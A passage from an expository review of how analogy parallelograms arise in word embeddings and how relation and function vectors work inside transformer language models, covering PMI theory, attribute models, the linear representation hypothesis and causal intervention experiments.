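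The assumption that context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors implies that every word has a positive PMI with itself, because a word's dot product with its own context vector would be a positive multiple of its squared length. But *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) points out that some words in real text have a negative PMI with themselves. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that the conditions are idealised and can help explain the pattern without holding exactly.

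Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, avoid both the even spread and the copied vectors. They say that one set of words paraphrases another if both sets have nearly the same neighbours. "King", for example, paraphrases "man" and "royal" together. For man, king, woman and queen, they compare passages where "king" and "woman" both occur with passages where "queen" and "man" both occur. They prove that in the PMI table

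queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error.

For each context word *x*, the paraphrase error is log [p(*x* | queen, man) / p(*x* | king, woman)]. The dependence error arises because "king" and "woman" may appear together more or less often than chance, as may "queen" and "man". If the two pairs depart from chance to a similar degree, most of this error cancels. To extend the result to short vectors, Allen and Hospedales assume only that compressing the table approximately preserves addition.

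The equation holds for any four words, however unrelated, so the explanation works only if the errors are small for good analogies. The paper proposing it gives one example, in which "queen" had the smallest total error of the words compared. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that one example is not systematic evidence, and *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* rejects the explanation.

### Words as lists of attributes

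In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) suggest why text might satisfy the ratio condition. They treat a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and assume that each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. They derive their coordinates from the way attributes affect co-occurrence, whereas Rumelhart and Abrahamson chose the coordinates of their kinship cube by hand.

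Their model starts from the ratio M, which is how often two words occur together divided by how often they would by chance. PMI is the logarithm of M. M is a product with one factor for each attribute. In the symmetric version, where both values of an attribute are equally common, the factor is 1 + *s* if the two words share the value and 1 − *s* if they don't. The strength *s* is between 0 and 1.

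The ratio condition then holds exactly, because changing a word from male to female changes only its gender factor. This change multiplies the probability of a female neighbour by (1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*), whether the word is "man" or "king".

### A model with two attributes

Suppose royalty has strength *s*₁ = 0.5 and gender has strength *s*₂ = 0.2. The factor for royalty is 1.5 or 0.5, and the factor for gender is 1.2 or 0.8. "King" and "queen" share royalty but not gender, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The full table is:

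| M | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

We can get vectors from this table through its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, here one for each word, that multiplication by the table only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and patterns with larger eigenvalues account for more of the table. In the order man, woman, king, queen, the patterns are:

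- the same value for every word, (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 4;
- royalty, (−1, −1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 4*s*₁ = 2;
- gender, (−1, 1, −1, 1), with eigenvalue 4*s*₂ = 0.8;
- the product of royalty and gender, (1, −1, −1, 1), with eigenvalue 4*s*₁*s*₂ = 0.4.

Each pattern becomes one coordinate, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. If *a* is a word's royalty and *b* its gender, each either +1 or −1, the word's vector (apart from a common scale) is

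(1, √*s*₁·*a*, √*s*₂·*b*, √(*s*₁*s*₂)·*ab*).

The offset from "man" to "king" is then (0, 1.41, 0, −0.63), and the offset from "woman" to "queen" is (0, 1.41, 0, 0.63). They differ only in the product coordinate. Their cosine is

(1 − *s*₂) / (1 + *s*₂) = 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67.

The cosine between the royalty offsets depends on the strength of gender, and the cosine between the gender offsets depends on the strength of royalty. The gender offsets, from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen", have a cosine of (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33.

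Using fewer dimensions can make the parallelogram more exact. If we keep only the two patterns with the largest eigenvalues, "man" and "woman" land on the same point. Adding the gender pattern separates them and gives a perfect parallelogram, but then adding the product pattern distorts it.

Taking logarithms removes the problem altogether, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. For words with attributes (*a*, *b*) and (*a*′, *b*′),

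log M = constant + 0.55·*aa*′ + 0.20·*bb*′,

where 0.55 is half of log(1.5/0.5) and 0.20 is half of log(1.2/0.8). The formula contains no product of royalty and gender, so the vectors don't need a coordinate for it. Apart from a constant that cancels in every offset, a word sits at (0.74*a*, 0.45*b*). The offsets from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen" are both (1.48, 0), and their cosine is exactly 1. In the full model this holds for any number of attributes of any strength, even if one value of an attribute is rarer than the other. Word2vec and GloVe both fit logarithms, so they have this advantage without anyone having designed it for analogies.

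### Wikipedia, noise and missing pairs

Korchinski and colleagues compared the model with co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the 2013 analogy questions. Vectors built from the logarithms of the ratios scored higher than vectors built from the ratios, and their accuracy rose with the number of dimensions before levelling off.

In simulations with eight attributes and 256 words, the logarithm gave perfect accuracy with eight or more dimensions, whatever the strengths. The raw ratios did worse when the strengths varied widely. For example, two attributes with strengths 0.9 and 0.8 have a product of 0.72. Their product pattern therefore has a larger eigenvalue than a single attribute of strength 0.2 and enters the vectors first. The eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table vary widely, which is also evidence against the even spread that Arora and colleagues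 assumed, because an even spread would make them roughly equal.

Real counts are noisy, and no language has a word for every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues tested the effects of noise and missing words. Adding independent noise to each cell of the logarithmic table has little effect when the vocabulary is large. With *d* attributes, the eigenvalues of the attribute patterns grow in proportion to 2^*d*, while those of the noise grow only in proportion to 2^(*d*/2). For eight attributes, these factors are 256 and 16. Noise does reduce accuracy if the vectors have too many dimensions, because the extra dimensions contain mostly noise. In another simulation, they added noise and kept only 15% of the 4,096 words that twelve attributes allow, which removed more than 97% of the table. Accuracy was still excellent with twelve or more dimensions.

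The model also explains a finding that Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos published in 2020. As Korchinski and colleagues describe it, the offset from "king" to "queen" still resembles the one from "man" to "woman" when training leaves out all the co-occurrences of such pairs, including "actor" with "actress". In the model, this removes very little of the evidence. With eight attributes, the pairs that differ only in gender fill 256 of the table's 65,536 cells. The positions of "king" and "queen" depend mostly on how each word relates to all the others, such as "his", "her" and "duchess". When Korchinski and colleagues blanked out the pairs for each relation in the Wikipedia table, accuracy barely fell.

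The pair-removal results are good evidence that the geometry comes from a word's whole pattern of neighbours. The model is worse at predicting how parallel real offsets are. Without noise it predicts a cosine of 1, but the average for inflection in word2vec was about 0.3. Noise and multiple meanings must account for some of the gap. Korchinski and colleagues mention "bank" as a word that a single list of attributes can't describe.

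Attributes may also interact. If gender affects the neighbours of royal words differently from those of other words, the logarithmic table again contains a product term and the offsets diverge. The model therefore convincingly explains why offsets share a component, but not why that component is so small.

### Categories and hierarchies

Lists of attributes don't obviously cover the relation between "bird" and "animal". In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (May 2026), Nava and Wyart study this kind of relation using WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones. They assume that the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the number of links between them. In their data, average co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially, by about 70% per link.

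In a small example tree, "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Nava and Wyart prove that the eigenvectors follow the branches from coarse to fine. The leading eigenvector has the same sign for every word. The next separates plants from animals, and the ones after that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. With their fitted curve, the eigenvalue is about 2.7 for the split between plants and animals and 1.8 for each finer split. They found the same order in word2vec vectors and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, which are the vectors this language model uses to score each possible next word.

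If co-occurrence depends only on distance in the hierarchy, the offset from "fish" to "bird" is exactly perpendicular to the offset from "tree" to "flower", because all four distances between the two pairs are equal. The offsets from "animal" to "bird" and from "plant" to "flower" are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.03 on the fitted curve, so no single direction in such a space means "more specific". The same training method produces parallelograms when independent attributes shape the text and a branching arrangement when a hierarchy does, and both arrangements carry information about meaning.

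### Labels and minimal codes

Parallel offsets can also come from what a network has to output. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues published exact solutions for how they develop during training on labelled examples. In the simplest case, a two-layer network without nonlinear functions learns about items that vary in shape and colour. What reduces the cosine between the shape offsets is an interaction pattern that groups red squares with blue circles and blue squares with red circles. If ν is the eigenvalue of this pattern divided by the eigenvalue of the shape pattern, the cosine is

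(1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

This is the formula from the example with kings and queens, where ν was equal to *s*₂.

By the end of training, ν in the network's hidden layer equals the square root of the product of its values in the inputs and targets. If the inputs have perpendicular shape offsets (ν = 1) and the targets have nearly parallel ones (ν = 0.04), the hidden layer ends with ν = 0.2 and a cosine of 0.67 between its shape offsets. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, their ν is zero, so the hidden layer's offsets become perfectly parallel even if the inputs had no such structure.

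The solutions assume symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. When Yang and colleagues trained a deep image network, its score rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. The theory doesn't cover training on text, where the inputs and targets come from the same source and there are no labels for gender or royalty.

In a September 2026 proof, *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, Quigley derives parallelograms from compression instead. Quigley asks how few dimensions a set of vectors needs if a fixed linear rule for each feature must return exactly 1 for every item with the feature and exactly 0 for every item without it. There must also be a rule that returns 1 for every item.

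Quigley's example has four people: a published writer, an unpublished writer, a published non-writer and an unpublished non-writer. Three dimensions are enough. Four vectors in three dimensions can't be independent, so some combination of them, with weights *c*₁ to *c*₄ that are not all zero, must add up to zero. Applying each rule to that combination gives:

- *c*₁ + *c*₂ = 0, from the rule for writers;
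- *c*₁ + *c*₃ = 0, from the rule for published people;
- *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄ = 0, from the rule that always returns 1.

The only solutions are multiples of (1, −1, −1, 1). The first vector minus the second therefore equals the third minus the fourth, so the four vectors form a parallelogram.

The result depends on using as few dimensions as possible. In four dimensions, each person can have a separate axis. The rules still work perfectly, but the two offsets are perpendicular.

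Trained word vectors don't meet the theorem's conditions. Quigley tested GloVe and word2vec on 76 features that people list for everyday concepts and on more than a hundred WordNet categories. Exact rules for each set of features would have needed at most 166 dimensions, and the vectors had 300, but no feature had an exact rule. Quigley therefore attributes the parallelograms in trained vectors to co-occurrence, not to the theorem. Probes could still detect the features in words they weren't fitted on. For a typical feature, a probe scored a random word with the feature above a random word without it about 95% of the time.

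### Does a statistical origin debunk the representation?

If word statistics are enough to produce the geometry, it may seem wrong to treat a parallelogram as a sign that a model has a concept. Nava and Wyart make a similar argument about hierarchies. They argue that the arrangement of categories in language models "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism", because it already follows from how often pairs of words occur together. They were responding to researchers who had explained the arrangement by what it lets a model do, such as switch from "bird" to "fish" without affecting whether something is an animal.

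The same reasoning applies to parallelograms, arguably with more force, because Allen and Hospedales' equation holds for the PMI table itself, before any training. Someone could fill in the table by counting and find the same approximate parallelograms in its rows, but we would not conclude that the table understands royalty. Finding parallelograms in a trained model is therefore little evidence that it has a special mechanism for gender or analogy.

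A pattern can still carry information after we have explained where it comes from. We can read the temperature from the height of a mercury column because mercury expands as it warms. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, the words' hidden attributes cause the co-occurrences. In the symmetric case, each eigenvector of the logarithmic table, apart from the constant one, lists the value of one attribute for every word. Factorising the table therefore recovers the attributes, so a model that has learned the co-occurrence statistics has also learned the attributes.

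This reply depends on the assumption that real words have such attributes, which the parallelogram can't prove. The ratio condition doesn't involve attributes, and the ratios could match for some other reason. The vectors also reflect how people write. Allen and Hospedales note that word embeddings pick up stereotypes from their training text. If "nurse" mostly occurs near "she", its vector may lie on the female side, even though the word also applies to men.

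Of the four claims in the first section, the debunking argument bears mainly on use. It explains the regular geometry and isn't evidence against readable information. If anything, it explains how that information got there. The reply supports the claim of readable information, though Quigley's probes are better evidence for it than any parallelogram, because they test the features directly on new words. The reply also partly supports abstraction, since one direction serves for many different words. But a static embedding gives each word a single vector, so it can't show whether a direction keeps its meaning across contexts or formats.

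In word2vec, an offset between word vectors affects the model's predictions almost automatically. The model's only computation is a dot product, so adding the offset woman − man to the vector for "actor" multiplies the odds of each neighbouring word by the ratio of its odds near "woman" to its odds near "man". If the offset raises the odds of "she" eightfold when added to one word's vector, it does the same for every other word.

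A transformer has many layers between its input vectors and its output, and later layers may transform the direction or not use it at all. Gemma's unembeddings are used directly to compute its output, but their arrangement is little evidence of how the earlier layers led to a particular word. The model could still use a direction that began as a by-product of word statistics, and testing this requires changing the model's activations as it runs.

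## Relation vectors inside language models

Because a transformer's vector for a word depends on the text before it and changes from layer to layer, an offset between two words is defined only for a particular layer and pair of contexts. This makes parallelograms harder to define, but researchers can now test much more easily whether the model uses a vector, by changing its activations partway through the computation and letting it finish. They can add a vector to the residual stream, swap in activations from another prompt (activation patching), or set a component's output to zero (ablation).

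### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them new that year. Those papers don't all mean the same thing. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three versions:

- Offsets: woman − man, queen − king and all similar offsets lie along one line.
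- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from the model's activations, such as whether the next word will be French.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept, such as from English to French, without changing other concepts.

These versions roughly match the first three claims of the opening section, which concern regular geometry, readable information and use. Abstraction depends on how many contexts and formats a version holds for.

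Researchers also disagree about how many concepts the hypothesis covers. The survey distinguishes a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Curved representations, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, are evidence against the strong form. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover a feature that turns out not to be a direction.

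Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can change in isolation. Male–female is a concept because we can change "king" to "queen" without changing the language. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other. Gender and English–French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

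They then prove how the versions are connected at the model's last step. By then the model has turned the text so far into a vector λ, and it has an unembedding γ for each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to e^(λ·γ), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the offsets between male and female unembeddings all have the same direction, the dot product of λ with that direction measures how strongly the model favours the female word in any such pair, up to a scale that depends on the pair. Parallel offsets therefore guarantee a linear readout. A trained probe might find a different direction. For example, if French text were mostly about men, a gender probe could learn to rely partly on whether the text is French, but the offset would not include that correlation.

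The direction that steers the model can also differ from the offset. Suppose the unembeddings are king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). They form a perfect parallelogram with a gender offset of (1, 0) and a language offset of (1, 1). Adding the gender offset to λ raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1. But it also raises the log odds of "roi" over "king" by (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1, so the model becomes more likely to switch to French. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount and leaves the log odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

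### The causal inner product

In this example, the gender and language offsets have a cosine of 0.71, even though each concept can change without the other. This cosine has little meaning because training doesn't determine it. As with word2vec, we can transform the two sets of vectors together in ways that change the angles but not the predictions. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect ordinary angles to reflect meaning.

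They replace the dot product with a causal inner product, a rule for multiplying vectors that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. It has the form ⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀM*v* for a suitable matrix M. For the four words above, a suitable rule is

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*₁*v*₁ − *u*₁*v*₂ − *u*₂*v*₁ + 2*u*₂*v*₂,

which gives zero for (1, 0) and (1, 1). The same M also turns offsets into steering vectors. Multiplying M by the gender offset gives (1, −1), the vector that changed gender but not language, and multiplying it by the language offset gives (0, 1), which changes language but not gender. Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general, given enough separable concepts. The result is useful because word pairs are easy to collect, whereas pairs of prompts that differ in only one concept are not.

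To estimate M without listing every concept, Park and colleagues assume that knowing one thing about a random word in the vocabulary, such as that it is French, gives little information about a separable concept, such as its gender. Under this assumption, M can be the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. In the example, this gives exactly four times the M above, which leaves the angles the same. Other choices of M also meet the conditions, which leave as many free numbers as the space has dimensions. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among these options.

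They tested the theory on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, the tests found directions for gender, translation, grammatical forms and countries with their capitals, but not for parts and wholes, and the directions for separable concepts were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that directions are nearly perpendicular practically everywhere, even where they should not be. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Rescaling by the inverse covariance can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular whether or not the concepts are separable. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore weak support for the theory. Its predictions about steering are more informative, because a vector meant to change gender could easily fail to do so or could change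 the language too.

The theory also didn't at first cover the many concepts, such as "animal", that have no natural opposite to form pairs with. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends it to them. A more serious limit, which Lee and colleagues stress, is that the proofs apply only to the last layer, where the dot product with the unembeddings produces the output. Experiments usually find the most accurate probes and the most effective steering in the middle layers. The proofs can't justify methods that work there, and why those layers give better results is an open problem.

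### Which changes of coordinates each version survives

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates count as mere redescription. Different findings survive different changes:

| Finding | Changes that leave it intact |
|---|---|
| Two offsets are equal | Any invertible stretch, shear or rotation, and any shift |
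| A probe with a threshold separates two groups | Any invertible stretch, shear or rotation, and any shift |
| Two directions have a certain cosine | Rotations, shifts and uniform scaling |
| A steering vector has a certain length | Rotations and shifts |

Probes and steering vectors are both lists of numbers, but they change differently when the coordinates are rescaled. Suppose a probe's weights and a steering vector are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If we stretch the second coordinate tenfold, the steering vector becomes (1, 10), while the probe's weights become (1, 0.1) because the second weight has to shrink to give the same readings as before. The cosine is now about 0.2, even though the model's behaviour and the probe's accuracy are the same. Researchers often steer with a probe's weights or report that a probe and a steering vector point the same way. Both practices assume a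 particular geometry, which Yao and colleagues want researchers to state.

A model's architecture sometimes makes the geometry of its vectors arbitrary. An attention head, the part of a transformer that brings in information from other tokens, weights those tokens using dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In a standard head, multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse preserves these dot products, so the model computes the same function. But this can change the cosines between keys, so those cosines can't be a property of that function.

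Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained model's particular weights is a fact about that model, but say that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the same geometry appears in other training runs. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer causal tests, whose results depend on the model's output rather than on angles.

### Addition in the feed-forward layers

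Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for parallelograms in the computation itself, mainly in GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network takes the current token's vector and computes an update to add to it. The researchers applied the unembeddings to the residual stream after each layer to see what word the model would produce if it stopped there.

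One prompt gave Mogadishu as the capital of Somalia and then asked for the capital of Poland. The top word was "Poland" at layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. In such cases, the switch typically came when a feed-forward network added its output, *o*, to the residual stream. If the same *o* also turns "China" into "Beijing", then Warsaw − Poland and Beijing − China are the same offset, and the model has completed a parallelogram.

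To test this, the researchers used strings such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model is about to repeat "China", and nothing in the text suggests capital cities. When they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. Across the countries, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd and came first 21.3% of the time. A vector that capitalises words put the right form first 53.5% of the time, and a past-tense vector did so 7.8%of the time.

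The capital vector had no real effect on about 37% of countries. The researchers suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries that are rarely mentioned. Occasionally the vector led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

This test allowed the input word, such as "China", as an answer, so its 21.3% success rate isn't directly comparable to word2vec's higher scores. When the vector failed, the result was usually the input word. Word2vec also usually returned C when Linzen allowed the input words.

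If we ignore the later attention heads and the final rescaling, adding the fixed vector *o* changes the score of "Beijing" by the same amount whether the stream contains "China" or "Poland". The vector can therefore favour capitals over countries, but it leads to the right capital only if the stream already favours that one. A stream that contains "China", for example, must already favour "Beijing" over "Warsaw". Fournier and colleagues found a similar division in word2vec, where much of the answer's score came from its closeness to C.

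The capitalising vector also worked in reverse. In one task, the example showed that the answer should start with a capital letter. The intact model was 41% accurate, and removing the top third of its feed-forward networks cut this to 4.5%. Adding the vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to 0%. Opposite effects from adding and subtracting a vector are better evidence that the model uses it than an effect from only one of the two.

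The feed-forward networks seem to matter mostly when the model has to recall something. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, removing 24 of these networks cut accuracy by 73 points, to 1%, when the answer was a transformed word that did not appear in the prompt. When the model could copy the answer from the prompt, accuracy fell by only 17 points.

These results support the claim that models use relation vectors, but only for a few relations in one small model. They also give some evidence that the vectors are abstract, since a vector from one ordinary prompt worked in nonsense text, and the vector for capital cities also worked for American states. But in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, only the vector for capitalising words worked well. Merullo and colleagues also found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations. This excludes relations such as a country's official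 language, which many countries can share.

### From offsets to linear maps

Hernandez and colleagues tested a weaker kind of regularity in a paper published in 2024. As Lee and colleagues describe this line of work, it takes the vector for the subject of a fact, such as "Peru", at a middle layer and approximates the model's final vector for the object, such as "Lima", by a linear map:

object = W · subject + *b*.

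A shared offset is the special case in which W leaves every vector unchanged, so that only *b* is added. In general, the offset can differ for every subject. Suppose W rotates vectors by 90 degrees and *b* is zero. If Peru is at (1, 0) and Japan at (0, 1), then Lima is at (0, 1) and Tokyo at (−1, 0). The map gives both capitals exactly, but the offsets from country to capital are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are perpendicular.

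A linear map can also fit pairs by accident much more easily than an offset can. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an offset has 4,096 adjustable numbers and a linear map has nearly 17 million. Such a map can fit 4,097 pairs exactly, even with the capitals shuffled, provided the subjects' vectors are in general position, so only its accuracy on held-out pairs can show that it has captured a relation.

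Hernandez and colleagues found that linear maps worked well for some relations, such as country and capital, but not for others, such as company and chief executive, even though the models had learned both. A model can therefore learn a relation without representing it as a linear map, let alone as an offset.

A 2025 study by Merullo and others, which the survey also describes, offers a partial explanation. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, linear maps tended to work when the subject and object had often occurred together in the training text. Similarly, word2vec did much better on well-known capitals than on currencies. It is still unknown whether frequency is the cause, or the only cause.

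A good linear map shows that the object can be read from the subject's vector. To show that the model uses this information, researchers also have to change the vector so that the map yields a different object, then check whether the model's answer changes to match.

### How function vectors work

Function vectors begin with a causal test. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson describe the method, which Todd and colleagues developed:

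1. Run the model on prompts with consistent examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", and save each attention head's average output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with broken examples, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?".
3. Put one head's saved output into the broken run and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and average over many tasks.
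5. Add up the saved outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.

The researchers built function vectors from 20 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 100 in the 70B version. When they added these vectors to prompts with no examples, such as "fast:", the 8B model performed the task 50% of the time and the 70B model 58% of the time.

A function vector can't be an offset between words, because a single function vector can make a model give the opposite of either "hot" or "cold". No single offset can produce both answers, since the offset from "hot" to "cold" is the reverse of the one from "cold" to "hot". The function vector works for both words because later layers combine it with the word in the prompt.

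A language model could represent the relation "opposite" as a vector without placing opposites at a constant offset from each other. This could explain how the model solves analogies even though offsets between its word vectors predict human ratings poorly, as Liu and colleagues found.

Steering with function vectors is strong evidence that a model can use them. Testing abstraction means changing the form of the question.

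### The same concept in different formats

In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues gave two Llama 3.1 models prompts about translation, antonyms and categories (table → furniture). They wrote each relation as open-ended questions, as open-ended questions in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. Each version had 50 prompts, with five examples in each prompt.

Function vectors from open-ended questions clustered by concept, even across languages, while those from multiple-choice questions all clustered together, whatever the concept. For example, the function vector for choosing an antonym from a list was more similar to the one for choosing a category from a list than to the one for writing an antonym.

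The researchers tested whether the method had chosen the wrong heads because it used only one format. They scored the heads again on antonyms in all three formats, and 89% of the top 100 heads were the same, so the choice of prompts was not the problem.

They then chose heads by a different rule. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more alike when the prompts shared a concept, regardless of format. They added up the outputs of the top three heads and called the sum a concept vector. The average similarity between concept vectors for the same concept was about 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, so the vectors were fairly, though not perfectly, abstract.

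Concept vectors often matched the right concept even when the model's answer was wrong, so the model either failed to use that information or failed at a later step. With no examples in the prompt, concept vectors were also much weaker than function vectors, producing the right answer 14% of the time in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one.

They did change the answer when the prompt already contained the concept, as in the mix of antonyms and French translations from the opening section. Function vectors worked best when they came from English open-ended prompts like those in the test. When the vectors came from French prompts, concept vectors worked better. Neither kind had much effect when it came from multiple-choice prompts. But in the 2026 follow-up, which covered seven concepts and four models, concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts often remained effective.

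A result in the follow-up complicates the contrast. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from prompts in one format into prompts in another, they again identified the function-vector heads. The same heads therefore account for much of the causal effect in every format, but their output varies with the format. This is a kind of generality, but not abstraction as defined in the opening section, which requires one direction to work across formats.

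### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 study also tested "previous" and "next" in three forms. In one, the models continued familiar lists, such as Monday → Tuesday or seven → eight. In the others, they had to find the word or letter before or after a star in a scrambled line. The larger model could often do both tasks, scoring 98% on the lists and 62% on the lines with a star.

But the researchers found no head whose outputs grouped by "previous" and "next" across these forms. The score for this grouping never exceeded 0.16, while the verbal concepts reached 0.75. The vectors grouped instead by the particular list or by whether the items were words or letters.

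The researchers connect this to poor generalisation. They gave the larger model puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" and then shuffled the alphabet. Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% after moving two letters and zero after moving ten. Each alphabet had 20 prompts, so 35% is seven correct answers, and the trend is suggestive at best. It also doesn't show that a missing vector caused the failures.

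The negative result has at least two other possible explanations. The method detects only linear structure, and a model could represent order along a curve. The tasks may also have less in common than their names suggest, because remembering that Tuesday follows Monday is different from finding the word after a star. However, the verbal concepts passed a similar test, in which the models recalled an antonym in one format and chose it from a list of options in another. The result seems to show that these models lacked a single, easily found direction for "next", but not that they had no concept of it.

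### Removing the heads

If adding the outputs of the most abstract heads to a prompt has little effect, the model might work just as well without them. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* by removing heads from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models completed abstract patterns, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". The researchers ranked heads in two ways: by how consistently they represented a pattern across English words, German words, symbols and answer formats, and by their causal effect on the answer, as is done to find function vectors.

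Removing heads at random lowers accuracy, so the researchers measured the additional loss beyond random removal. When they removed heads in order of causal effect, this additional loss peaked at 42.6 percentage points, with an eighth of all heads removed. When they started with the heads whose representations were most consistent, it peaked at 20.7 points, with about a fifth removed. Both methods lowered accuracy more than random removal in every model.

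The models therefore seem to depend to some extent on the more abstract heads. But removing a fifth of a model's heads is a crude intervention, and heads with consistent representations may also have other functions. The two lists probably share some heads when each includes a fifth of the total. The larger loss from removing heads ranked by causal effect is expected, because they were ranked by how much they affected the answer.

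A smaller intervention made a model worse at using a pattern without removing the information about it that a probe could read. Pinier and colleagues removed the 130 heads in Llama 3.1 70B that attended most to repeated symbols. The model's accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a probe could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later heads with 100% accuracy.

### Why language models fail at analogies

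None of these experiments used full A:B::C:D analogies like those people solved in 1973. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B handle problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ?" They started with 50,000 analogies built from a database of facts and applied two filters.

The first filter checked that a model could correctly say who wrote each book when asked directly. The second removed analogies that the model could complete from "*1984* is to" alone, or with "Jane Austen" left out of the prompt. This rules out answers based only on closeness to C, the rival explanation in both the human and the word2vec tests. The researchers then sampled 500 correct and 500 incorrect analogies for each model.

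To trace how information reached the last token, the researchers blocked its attention to one earlier part of the analogy at a time. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or *1984* in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. This suggests that by those layers, the position of "Jane Austen" carries much of what the model needs from the first pair. When the model answered incorrectly, blocking "as" also had a large effect.

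The researchers next asked what these positions contained. They took the vector at "Jane Austen" and inserted it into a new prompt. This prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "*Persuasion* is to" followed by the inserted vector. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. They recovered the relation much more often in correct cases than in incorrect ones, but facts about the individual names were present in both.

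A weakness of this measure is that the new prompt includes *Persuasion*, so the model might work out the relation afresh from a vector that contained only the identity of Jane Austen. The gap between correct and incorrect cases is still informative, but it could partly reflect that some relations are harder for the model to put into words.

Two further experiments tried to repair wrong answers:

| Result | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
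|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Remaining errors corrected by patching | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Corrected in total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

For the first repair, they replaced the A:B pair with one from an analogy the model had completed correctly, using three relations (author, composer and official language). For the errors that remained, they copied the vector for B, such as "Jane Austen", from one layer into the position of "as" at another layer. This often worked, particularly when they took the vector from the early or middle layers and inserted it into the early ones. They conclude that models fail partly by not extracting the relation and partly by not applying it to the new item. But people usually find a relation easy to apply once they have identified it.

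The repairs are causal tests, but the percentages probably overstate the effect. The researchers selected problems the model got wrong, so some answers might have improved with any new wording. The patching figures come from the best combination of layers, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 combinations to choose from. Copying in vectors from unrelated pairs would show how many of the corrections depend on the relation.

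Even if the percentages are accurate, the patched vector contains everything the model has computed at "Jane Austen", including facts about the author. The experiment shows that the model can use something in this vector to complete the analogy. It doesn't isolate a direction for "author of" or show that the same direction would work for other authors or in other formats.

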